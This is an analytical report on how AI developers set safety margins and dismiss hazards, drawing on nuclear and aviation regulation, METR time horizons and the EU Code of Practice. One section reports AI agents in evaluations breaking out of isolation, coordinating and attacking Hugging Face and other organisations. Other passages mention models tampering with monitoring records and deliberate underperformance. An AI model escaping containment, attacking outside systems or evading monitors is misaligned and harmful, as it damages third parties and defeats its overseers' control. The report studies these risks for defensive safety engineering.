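Google DeepMind's margin is the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical capability levels, the levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The second version, from February 2025, replaced these intervals with regular testing, and DeepMind said it might test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress made the margin inadequate. The third version, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025, keeps the alert thresholds.

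| | Early promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: buffer | Sixfold effective compute (2023) | No number (2026) |
| Anthropic: interval | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
| Google DeepMind: buffer | Alert before the critical level, no general size (2024) | The same (2025) |
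| Google DeepMind: interval | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of further training | Regular tests, no fixed interval |

At least one alert has gone off. In 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability without reaching the level itself. The company said it had sped up its work on safeguards because later versions might reach the level within months. The alert worked as it should, since the company kept studying the hazard and used the time to prepare. But DeepMind did not state how far the alert threshold was from the critical level, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time it had.

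### Calculating a margin

A developer could publish that distance if it measured capability on a scale with a known rate of growth. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 8 hours. Horizons double every four months, and the developer tests every six. Between tests, the horizon grows by a factor of

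2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

To be sure of a warning before the model reaches 8 hours, the developer has to set the alert at 8/2.8, or about 2.8 hours. If better elicitation could double the measured result, the alert has to come down by half again, to 1.4 hours. In general, with a threshold *T*, a test interval *t*, a doubling time *d* and a factor *e* for poor elicitation,

alert = *T* / (2^(*t*/*d*) × *e*)

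The growth term covers the first of the Code's three uncertainties, and *e* covers part of the second. The formula has no term for failing safeguards because the developer argues that the model lacks the ability.

The doubling time is contested. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, against about seven months over the whole period from 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives about four months, for a horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The choice changes the alert considerably:

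| Doubling time | Alert, tests every six months | With a factor of two for elicitation | Alert, tests every three months | With a factor of two for elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.9 hours | 1.0 hour | 3.9 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 7 months | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 5.9 hours | 3.0 hours |

These alerts leave no time to respond. If the developer needs two months to run further tests and install safeguards, it should allow for eight months of growth instead of six. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows fourfold in that period, so the alert falls to 2 hours, or 1 hour with the allowance for elicitation. Faster progress has an even larger effect. If progress doubled in speed just after a test, the horizon would double every two months and grow eightfold before the next test. The developer would have needed an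 alert at 1 hour even with perfect elicitation and no time set aside to respond.

This method is limited for the strongest models because their time horizons are hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. The 8-hour threshold in the example is therefore out of date for the strongest models, and a developer would need a higher one to get any advance warning. With a threshold of 64 hours, a doubling time of four months and tests every six months, the alert would be set at about 23 hours, which is in the range METR calls unreliable.

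### When capability has no unit, or jumps

The main objection to all such calculations is that capability has no agreed unit. A milligram per litre means the same in every laboratory, but a model with a time horizon of 4 hours on software tasks may be far better or worse at planning a laboratory experiment than that figure suggests. Effective compute measures what goes into a model rather than what it can do. A threefold margin on one scale may therefore be hardly any margin on another.

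Capability may also jump. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds need margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The same possibility makes it hard to say how wide a margin should be. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that manages each step 80 per cent of the time completes the attack in about 1 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, and at 95 per cent in 36 per cent. A tester who tried only the full attack might see one model fail every time and the next succeed in a third of attempts, even though the underlying ability had improved quite steadily.

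The example also suggests testing proxy tasks of graded difficulty as a remedy. A developer that measured single steps, then sequences of five and ten, would see the improvement long before the full attack worked. But the developer would have to know the steps, and a model might find a route that skips the hardest one.

More frequent tests reduce the growth that a margin has to cover. In the example with a four-month doubling time, testing every three months instead of six raises the alert level from 2.8 to 4.8 hours. However, Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule suggests that full tests can get worse at that pace. As a compromise, the Code offers lighter, often automated tests between the full ones. Providers choose what triggers these lighter tests, which may be a date, an amount of training compute, new tools or wider user access. A test triggered by compute or new tools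 can catch a sudden change that tests on fixed dates would miss, as long as it is sensitive enough.

The remaining option is a wider margin, which produces more false positives. If testers had brought out a model's full ability, an alert at 1.4 hours would go off ten months before the model reached the 8-hour threshold. If the alert forced the developer to halt a release, this would be very expensive, and the developer would have a strong motive to raise the alert level. If the alert only triggers deeper tests, as failing the first tier does for a chemical, the added expense is modest and the developer can afford to set the level low. A developer that cannot say how large a jump might be has no basis for calculating a margin, and should keep the hazard on its list.

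## Defence in depth for hazards judged negligible

A safety margin helps when an estimate is somewhat wrong, but much less when assessors have misunderstood the hazard, as they would have with ethinylestradiol if they had relied on short tests with fish. Engineers guard against such misunderstandings with defence in depth, which means putting several independent layers of protection between a source of harm and the people it could hurt. The NRC (1999) traced the principle to regulators' caution, which it summed up in the question "what if we are wrong".

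### Layers that work against any hazard

A layer of defence can protect against a wrongly dismissed hazard only if there was another reason to build it. A flood wall protects a plant only from floods, so if assessors decide that floods are negligible, nobody builds it. Engineers build a containment building to hold in radioactive material whatever damages the reactor core, so it is still there if one of the possible causes was wrongly dismissed.

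Fukushima Daiichi had both kinds of protection in 2011. TEPCO's tsunami defences were far too low, but one emergency generator at the sixth reactor stood on slightly higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater. It kept running, and operators used it to keep the fifth and sixth reactors safe.

For an AI model, a filter that recognises questions about pathogens is like the flood wall, because it guards against one kind of hazard. A limit on which computers the model can reach is more like the containment building, because it works whatever the model would have done on those computers. But no layer covers every hazard. A containment building can't contain a release from spent fuel stored outside it, and a limit on network access doesn't stop a model from manipulating the people it talks to.

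In the earlier example of a dangerous-capability test, a negative result left a 2.3 per cent chance that the model was capable of the harm. If a general layer would stop nine in ten of the harms such a model might cause, the chance that the model is capable and the layer fails is 0.23 per cent. If the developer adds layers only for hazards on its list, a dismissed hazard gets none, and the chance remains 2.3 per cent.

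American regulators think of a reactor's protection as four successive layers. The comparison with AI below is loose, but it shows which layers wrongly dismissing a hazard would remove.

| Reactor layer | Possible AI counterpart | Does it depend on the developer having kept the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| A robust design that survives hazards and avoids disturbances | Training that makes the model less inclined to cause harm | Partly, since training covers the kinds of harm that staff foresaw |
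| Prevention of core damage after a disturbance | Filters for particular kinds of request | Yes |
| Containment of radioactive material | Limits on the model's tools, permissions and network access | Mostly not |
| Protection of the public, for instance by evacuation | Withdrawing the model, warning those affected and repairing the damage | No |

A developer that lets people download its model gives up much of the last two layers, because it can neither restrict nor recall the copies.

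### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Reactor owners sometimes ask to remove a layer because their risk estimates suggest that it hardly matters. The main American guidance on such requests is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. It has five principles:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
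2. The change is consistent with defence in depth.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effect of the change by measuring performance.

An owner is expected to meet all five, and a low risk estimate helps mainly with the fourth. This matters for screening because a PRA cannot show the benefit of a layer against a hazard that assessors have left out. Suppose a plant has a spare generator on high ground, and its assessors have wrongly screened out floods. According to the PRA, removing the generator would raise the core damage frequency by only 10⁻⁸ a year. But removing it would also raise the frequency of core damage from floods by 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, 500 times as much. An owner that relied on the PRA alone would remove the generator and leave the plant unprotected against those floods.

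The NRC keeps defence in depth for a similar reason. It wants protection against unforeseen failures, which appear in neither the PRA nor traditional engineering analyses. It concedes that it could in theory let owners remove every measure not needed for adequate protection, but it chose a stricter policy because estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to frontier AI, which is a much younger industry with poorer estimates.

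To assess the second principle, owners go through seven considerations. They should:

- keep a reasonable balance among the layers;
- avoid relying too much on procedures in place of equipment;
- preserve redundant, independent and diverse systems;
- guard against failures with a common cause;
- maintain several barriers against a radioactive release;
- guard against human error;
- stay within the intent of the plant's design criteria.

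Risk estimates can support the case that the layers remain balanced, but they cannot be the only support. The NRC's preference for equipment over procedures also applies to AI. A developer that replaced a technical block on network access with an instruction for staff to check each test's settings would need to justify relying on them so heavily.

Containment is needed even when the estimated probability of an accident is very low. The AP1000 reactor has an estimated core damage frequency from internal events of less than one in a million per year. AP1000s in the United States are licensed under the newer procedure. Under the NRC's guidance for such plants, the containment should still stay leaktight for about 24 hours after core damage in the more likely severe accidents.

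Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a plant's licence rather than hazard screening. The NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2009) describes the guide's five principles as applicable to a broad range of reactor regulation. Still, assessors can drop a hazard from a PRA without considering any of them. The principles apply later, when the owner uses the resulting estimate as a reason to remove protection.

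### Aviation's single-failure rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is stricter about the worst outcomes. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, revised section 25.1309 of the rules for large aircraft. Under the revised section, a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure".

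The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that accompanies the rule, defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Designers also have to assume that any single part or connection may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". They are therefore not allowed to build an aircraft that would crash if one part failed, even if they calculate that the part fails only once in a trillion hours.

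A nuclear assessor may dismiss a hazard because it is rare enough, but the FAA almost never accepts rarity as a reason to dismiss a single failure. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed reasoning supports the FAA's approach, because nobody can test a part for a trillion hours, so estimates of how rarely it fails depend on assumptions that may be wrong. The FAA accepts exceptions where the failure would be catastrophic only under extremely remote conditions, or where the physics makes the failure implausible. Separate requirements cover some other dangers, such as fragments of a broken engine rotor.

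The agency also counts several failures as one if the designer cannot show that they are independent. For example, if ice can block a sensor and its identical spare at the same time, losing both may count as a single failure.

A backup may also have failed without anyone noticing, so the FAA added a requirement for catastrophes that require two failures, one of which may stay hidden for more than one flight. The designer must show that further protection is impractical. With the hidden failure present, the chance of catastrophe from the remaining failures must be at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The combined probability of the hidden failures must also be at most one in 1,000.

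In the FAA's example, a hidden failure is present with a probability of one in 1,000 and the other part fails once in a million hours, so the combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A design with a hidden failure present a tenth of the time and a second part that fails once in 100 million hours has the same combined probability, but it would break the rule because the aircraft would depend on one part for a tenth of its flying time.

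Engineers had assessed aircraft against a "single fault" criterion since the early years of aviation, but the clause about single failures was added to section 25.1309 later. An older text of the section, which CustomsMobile still reproduces, requires only that a failure preventing safe flight and landing be extremely improbable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Designers apply the single-failure rule only to failures they have classified as catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, they classify failures early, in a functional hazard assessment that determines how much analysis each function needs. For some systems, a simple review is enough. The assessment therefore works much like screening. Boeing made a serious mistake in such an assessment for the 737 MAX.

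Boeing had added a flight-control function called MCAS. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. On two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, a false sensor reading activated it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing classified unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control function in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about three seconds. This classification meant that Boeing did not have to trace the failure's causes and effects with its more rigorous methods, and could let MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report on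 the first 737 MAX crash that a more severe classification should have led Boeing to avoid relying on a single sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the classification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause this. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. According to the Indonesian committee, Boeing's tests had not covered repeated activations either.

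There had been contrary evidence in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Boeing never dropped the hazard from its list, so this was not strictly a wrong dismissal. But the low classification had similar effects, because it meant Boeing did not have to do the detailed analysis or install a second sensor. The Indonesian committee found that the single sensor met all certification requirements under Boeing's assumptions. Because the classification determines where a single-failure rule applies, the rule cannot correct a mistake in the classification.

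The missing layer would have cost little compared with the accidents. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required software that compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. The revised function activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. A month later, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and directs the FAA to require realistic assumptions about pilots' response times.

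The FAA developed the 2024 rule from working-group recommendations completed by 2010, and also cites safety board recommendations from 1999 to 2014. In the last of these, the board asked for guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 and issued the guidance in 2024.

Manufacturers should now verify that pilots will notice a warning and can be expected to act on it in time, and consider what happens if they do not. But the FAA still lets manufacturers treat the pilots' response as successful if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate crew error numerically, so the safety case still includes a judgement about how people behave.

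### Why independence matters

The pilots were the 737 MAX's second layer of defence. The false sensor reading weakened that layer too, because it set off extra warnings that distracted the pilots from the stabiliser. When one fault disables several layers, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose two barriers each fail one time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause then defeats the pair with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the other failures coincide with a probability of 0.009² = 0.000081. In general, if *p* is the chance that one barrier fails and *β* is the shared fraction,

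P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

The total is about 0.00108, or roughly one in 900. That is almost eleven times the failure rate the simple multiplication gives for the pair, and nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause. The source of the risk also determines which improvements are worth making.

| Design | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Two barriers with no shared cause | 1 in 10,000 |
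| Two barriers with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 900 |
| A third barrier exposed to the same shared cause | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two barriers, each failing half as often, with a tenth still shared | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Two barriers with the shared fraction cut to a hundredth | about 1 in 5,000 |

The third barrier adds almost nothing. It would have been worth a factor of 100 if all three had been independent.

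The flood at Fukushima Daiichi was a shared cause of this kind. TEPCO's air-cooled generators for the second and fourth reactors, which did not need seawater cooling, also survived the tsunami, but the water flooded the switchgear that distributed their power.

The NRC describes two ways to protect against common causes of failure. An owner can prevent the cause itself, such as faulty installation, poor maintenance or extreme weather. Or it can remove what links the components, by separating them physically or using equipment that works on different principles or comes from different manufacturers. The NRC accepts that barriers cannot be completely independent in every accident.

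### Shared causes in AI safeguards

AI developers often use language models in several layers of defence. A developer might filter users' requests with one model, monitor the main model's actions with another, and have a third summarise the monitoring records for staff. If all three models come from the same family, they may fail to recognise the same kind of harm, which could then pass through all three layers.

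Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same test method. Suppose a developer uses one set of test questions to argue that its model lacks a capability, tune its filter and decide how closely to monitor users. If the questions miss an important route to harm, the developer wrongly dismisses the hazard and also weakens the layers that should have caught the mistake. In the example with a 2.3 per cent chance of a wrong dismissal, a layer that stopped nine harms in ten reduced the figure to 0.23 per cent. If that layer shares the test's blind spot in half the cases where the test was wrong, it lets through 55 per cent of the harms instead of 10 per cent. The figure is then about 1.3 per cent, more than five times that for an independent layer.

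Safeguards may also be linked through shared records. Barrett and colleagues warn that an attack on the assurance infrastructure itself can lead to harm. If a model could alter the records that its evaluators and monitors both use, it could defeat both at once.

Developers can make safeguards less likely to fail together by using different kinds of protection. For example, ordinary software that denies a model access to a system does not depend on another model recognising danger. A monitor from a different company adds some diversity, though probably less than one might expect, because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods. External evaluators may also add diversity if they use their own methods.

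Developers can also measure whether two filters fail independently. If each filter misses 100 of 10,000 harmful test requests and their errors are independent, only about one request should get past both. If 11 get past both, the pair fails at the rate calculated above, and examining those 11 requests may reveal the shared cause. The result applies only to requests like those in the test.

### AI agents that left their test environments

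Isolation is a general layer of protection for dangerous tests, because a model that cannot reach outside systems cannot damage them, whatever it tries to do. But isolation also tempts developers to treat harm to outsiders as impossible and leave out other protections.

Isolation failed during a July 2026 evaluation, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

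These facts show that a control failed, but not whether either company had wrongly dismissed the hazard, which would mean that staff had left out other protection because they trusted the isolation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. This delay would fit a decision to rely on isolation, but it would equally fit a second layer that was meant to detect harm outside the test and did not work in time.

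Misconfiguration, the cause in Anthropic's case, is a typical source of common-cause failure. If many agents run in one environment, a single wrong setting can remove the isolation from all of them, so testing more agents does not make the setup safer.

Under a rule like the FAA's, a developer would assume that the isolation fails and consider the consequences. If the failure would seriously harm other organisations, the developer would need another safeguard that did not depend on the same settings, such as an automatic shutdown triggered by unexpected outside connections. It could also give the agents less powerful tools to limit the damage they could do outside. Either measure would help even if the developer believed that the agents could not get out.

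### Cost, complexity and false confidence

The obvious objection to adding a layer of defence against a negligible hazard is that it probably wastes money. The NRC (1999) admitted that the main weakness of its traditional rules was that they could not quantify how much each piece of equipment mattered. Since 1995 its policy has been to use risk assessment partly to reduce unnecessary caution. The industry has also resisted detailed requirements. In comments on the draft guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute complained that its "factors" of defence in depth might be too prescriptive. In the final guide, the NRC explains that the seven considerations help owners assess a change and do not define how they must achieve defence in depth.

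For layers against one named hazard, the objection is usually right. Nobody needs a tsunami wall at an inland plant. It is much weaker for general layers, because they cover every dismissal at once. If a developer drops 50 hazards and each decision has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong dismissal is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A separate safeguard for each hazard might not be worth its price, but one layer that covers most of them could be.

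Complexity is a more serious problem, since a new layer can fail in new ways. MCAS was itself added to meet a safety requirement about how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Frequent checks can also do harm. The FAA gives the example of a complicated inspection between flights, when mechanics are more likely to make mistakes than at a maintenance centre. It accepts that a hidden failure may last longer in such a case. It also tells designers to limit false alarms, which AI monitors can produce in large numbers. These are good reasons to prefer a few simple layers, such as a hard limit on access, to many complicated ones.

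Layers can also create false confidence, because the people responsible for each one may relax when they know about the others. Barrett and colleagues have a related worry that safety documents, especially those written with AI's help, can look coherent even when nobody properly understands the system. A long list of safeguards can also give decision-makers the impression that someone does.

A developer may also count a layer twice. For example, it may dismiss a hazard because access limits would contain any harm, then cite the same limits as a backup in case the dismissal is wrong. If the limits fail, the developer loses both the grounds for dismissal and the backup. It can avoid this by identifying the layers that each dismissal relies on and looking for backup among the others. It can also test each layer with the rest switched off, which would show whether one layer provides all the protection.

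### Deliberate misuse

Defence in depth is better suited to accidents than to attacks. The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that its guidance covers. Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for the weakest part of an aircraft, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor predictor of how often an attacker will succeed.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If two independent barriers each fail one time in 100, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of getting through both. If each barrier shares a tenth of its failures with the other, the chance is about 66 per cent. An attacker who can tell which barrier stopped an attempt may be able to defeat them one at a time, which could take about 200 attempts on average instead of 10,000.

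These figures assume that the developer does nothing while the attempts continue. If it closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance of success falls to about 2 per cent per account, even with the shared failures. An attacker can open more accounts, so the developer also needs a way to recognise the same person across accounts. Detection and response therefore matter more than another barrier of the same kind when the hazard is misuse.

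Measures that limit the damage after an attack do not depend on how the attacker got through. Hospitals can treat an infection, and companies can restore data from backups, whether or not an AI developer had dismissed the hazard. But developers control few of these measures, and the organisations that do may not know they are the last layer of defence.

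## Recording, checking and reopening a dismissal

Layers of defence can limit the damage from a wrong dismissal, but the hazard stays off the list until someone reopens the decision. That person needs to know what the assessors decided and why. For nuclear plants, EPRI expects a complete record of the team, its data sources, the criteria it applied and the decisions it made. It calls this record a key but sometimes overlooked output of screening.

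An AI developer needs a longer record, because its dismissals often depend on a particular version of a model and can go out of date within months. The record should also include the assumptions behind the decision, the name of the person responsible, and the conditions that would invalidate the decision.

### A sample entry

An imaginary developer might record the dismissal of a cyber hazard like this:

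| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An amateur uses the model to take over the control system of a water utility |
| Model tested | Version 4, with web access and a tool for running code, but no memory between sessions |
| Criterion | Inability: the model could not do this even with every safeguard off |
| Evidence | No success in 300 independent attempts on simulated control systems; the best attempt completed four of nine steps |
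| Assumptions | The simulations are no harder than real systems; amateurs cannot get more out of the model than the testers did; the model did not underperform on purpose |
| Known weakness | The simulations copy equipment from only two manufacturers |
| Safeguards the decision relies on | None, so filters and access limits still count as backup |
| Responsible | The head of cyber testing; a reviewer from another team agreed |
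| Reopen if | An attempt completes six steps; the model gets new tools, memory or more computing time; a similar model succeeds elsewhere; someone reports a real attempt |
| Expires | After three months, or with the next version if that comes first |

A reviewer can use this entry to challenge the dismissal without repeating the tests. By the rule of three, 300 failures put the success rate below about 1 per cent per attempt. But an attacker with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The dismissal therefore depends mostly on how far the best attempt got, and the reviewer might reasonably ask the developer to keep the hazard on its list.

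The conditions for reopening a dismissal need to be observable. Staff can check whether an attempt has completed six steps, but they would argue over whether each new version of the model was "much more capable". Someone also has to run the test and read the incident reports, or a condition could be met without anyone noticing.

At an hour each, 300 records would take one person about eight weeks to write. Most can be much shorter than the sample, since a sentence or two is enough for a physically impossible hazard.

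### Peer review and walkdowns

In the nuclear industry, outside reviewers check the screening. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2012 guidelines, they look at how the assessors identified hazards, which criteria they chose, how they applied the qualitative criteria, and how they carried out the bounding analyses, numerical screening and site inspection. The guidelines recommend at least two reviewers. The technical lead should have ten years' experience of probabilistic risk assessment and have carried out or managed this kind of work. The reviewers judge whether the assessors met each of 17 requirements, and any problem the owner must fix is called a "finding".

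The guidelines allow one to three person-days for all this. For the 68 hazards in EPRI's catalogue, that is 7 to 21 minutes each, assuming eight-hour days. This is plenty of time to check the dismissal of a tsunami at an inland plant, but not an argument like Lin's about hail, which covers the outdoor equipment piece by piece. Reviewers can find a missing hazard or a misapplied criterion in that time, but they have to accept much of the evidence without checking it.

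The institute's later guidance for advanced reactors, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), requires reviewers who are independent of the original study. It describes a broad examination followed by a closer look at parts of the analysis, depending on what the reviewers find. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but reviewers may never look closely at a wrong dismissal that has a tidy justification.

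Walkdowns, in which staff inspect the plant in person, can reveal problems that don't appear in the paperwork, but inspectors miss problems too. In January 2014, heavy rain sent about 50,000 gallons of water into a building at the St. Lucie plant in Florida through electrical conduits that lacked flood seals. The owner's staff had inspected the plant's flood protection in 2012 without noticing that the seals were missing.

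A peer review normally happens once, unless the owner changes the analysis substantially. Between reviews, the owner has to keep the PRA up to date. The 2012 guidelines include a checklist for this, covering changes to the plant, new methods and the experience of other plants. Owners must also consider what a change means for earlier decisions that relied on the PRA and affect safe operation. The guidelines recommend a comprehensive update at least every three years, but no more than once a year.

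A dismissed hazard is not in the PRA model, so staff could update the whole model without thinking about it. EPRI's yearly surveillance of hazard data helps prevent this. EPRI also lists revised standards, re-evaluations for the NRC and new climate projections as reasons to revisit the screening.

### What American plants found after 2011

The largest reopening of this kind followed the Fukushima accident. In March 2012 the NRC asked the owners of all American reactors to inspect their protection against floods and earthquakes, and to re-evaluate both hazards with current data and methods. It had last asked for a systematic examination of external hazards about two decades earlier.

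Bloomberg News reviewed the correspondence on flooding in 2019. It counted 54 plants, out of about 60, that faced a flood hazard their designers had not allowed for:

- 53 plants faced heavier rain than their design covered.
- 25 faced higher floods from rivers and streams.
- 19 faced a higher storm surge.
- 19 faced three or more kinds of flooding beyond their design.

These results matter for screening because assessors may drop a hazard if the plant's design already covers something worse. At 53 plants, an assessor could no longer use that ground for intense rain, even though nothing at the plant had changed. The figures do not mean that assessors had wrongly dismissed flooding at nine plants in ten, because most plants had some flood protection and water above the design level does not always reach anything important.

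The re-evaluations led to more analysis and, at some plants, new flood protection. The NRC also ordered every plant to prepare for extreme events that its design did not cover, and owners did so mainly with portable pumps and generators. In January 2019, however, the NRC's commissioners voted three to two against a general rule that would have made owners prepare this equipment for the re-evaluated hazards. The majority preferred to deal with the new figures plant by plant. Reopening a decision revealed the error at dozens of plants but did not by itself settle what their owners had to do about it.

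### Updates under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice asks AI providers for several of the same things. A provider must update its report on a model if one of the conditions it listed as undermining its safety justification occurs. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, it must also do so if:

- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools change materially;
- people start to use the model in materially different ways;
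- the model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings show that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate, or much better tests become available.

If the provider makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. Providers of the most capable models also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

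The provider assesses its whole framework once a year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework. It checks whether the framework suits the models the provider expects to have over the next 12 months, and whether staff have followed it. The provider could also use this assessment to review its dismissed hazards, but the Code does not require this.

After release, providers must keep monitoring the model, for instance through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. These evaluators could find a hazard that the provider had dismissed, because the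 Code does not require them to leave the choice of findings to the provider.

The Code's duties are strongest for risks that the provider has identified as systemic. A hazard that the provider rejected at the identification stage has no safety justification, and therefore no list of conditions that could undermine that justification. The hazard can still return, because each time the provider goes through the identification process, it has to take into account monitoring results, incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office. But the Code lets providers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and a provider may decide that this includes its old reasons for rejecting a hazard.

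Providers must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Dismissing a hazard is surely such a decision, but it would be better if the Code required a list of dismissed hazards with the reason for each. The AI Office could then compare different providers' lists and ask why one had dismissed a hazard that another had kept.

### Fewer checks for "similarly safe" models

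A provider that shows a new model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model does not need outside evaluation before release. It also does not have to give evaluators free access for the risk in question after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update.

These exemptions save work if the first assessment was right, but they also remove the people most likely to notice if it was wrong. Suppose outside evaluators have a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular mistake each time they test a model, and each test is independent. If they test only the reference model, there is a 50 per cent chance that they miss the mistake. If they also test four later models, the chance that they miss it every time is about 3 per cent. The real difference is smaller, because evaluators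 who use the same methods tend to miss the same things, but it is probably still substantial.

Some reference models have never had a full assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Here the absence of known problems replaces the analysis that later models need.

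When a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or do all the work it had skipped for the models that relied on it. Those models can stay on the market in the meantime. A developer may replace its best model in less than six months, so a model could spend most of its useful life under an assessment that is no longer accepted. The general duty to update a report whose justification has failed still applies and may force the provider to act earlier.

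### Estimating how many dismissals are wrong

Conditions for reopening help a developer find dismissals that later events have undermined. They help much less with dismissals that were wrong from the start, because those hazards can cause harm without anything changing. To estimate how many dismissals were wrong from the start, a developer can analyse a random sample of dismissed hazards in full.

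Suppose a team has dismissed 300 hazards, re-examines a random sample of 30 and finds that none was wrongly dismissed. By the rule of three, up to about 3/30, or a tenth, of the dismissals could still be wrong. The exact limit is slightly lower, at about 27 hazards, because the sample covers a noticeable part of the list. If 27 dismissals were wrong, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time.

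| Dismissals re-examined out of 300, none wrong | Wrong dismissals there could still be (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 27 |
| 60 | 13 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 150 | 4 |
| 189 | 2 |

A small sample will therefore usually reveal a bad screening process, but it cannot show that a process is excellent. If a third of the dismissals were wrong, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of the wrong ones. To show that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, the developer would have to re-examine well over half the list.

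The calculation also assumes the second look always finds the mistake. If it finds only half of the wrong dismissals it examines, a clean sample of 30 is compatible with about 58 wrong dismissals, nearly a fifth of the list. The developer can measure the detection rate by mixing in dismissals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. The planted mistakes have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

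Concentrating on the dismissals with the least durable grounds is sometimes a better use of effort than sampling purely at random. Suppose 60 of the 300 dismissals rest on the model's inability to do something, and the other 240 on more durable reasons. A random sample of 30 would include only about six of the inability cases. If the developer drew all 30 from those 60 cases and found no mistakes, it could be fairly confident that at most four of the 60 were wrong, though it would have learned nothing about the other 240. It should also favour hazards with large potential losses, since one wrong dismissal about a pandemic could matter more than all the others together.

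### Comparing incidents with the list

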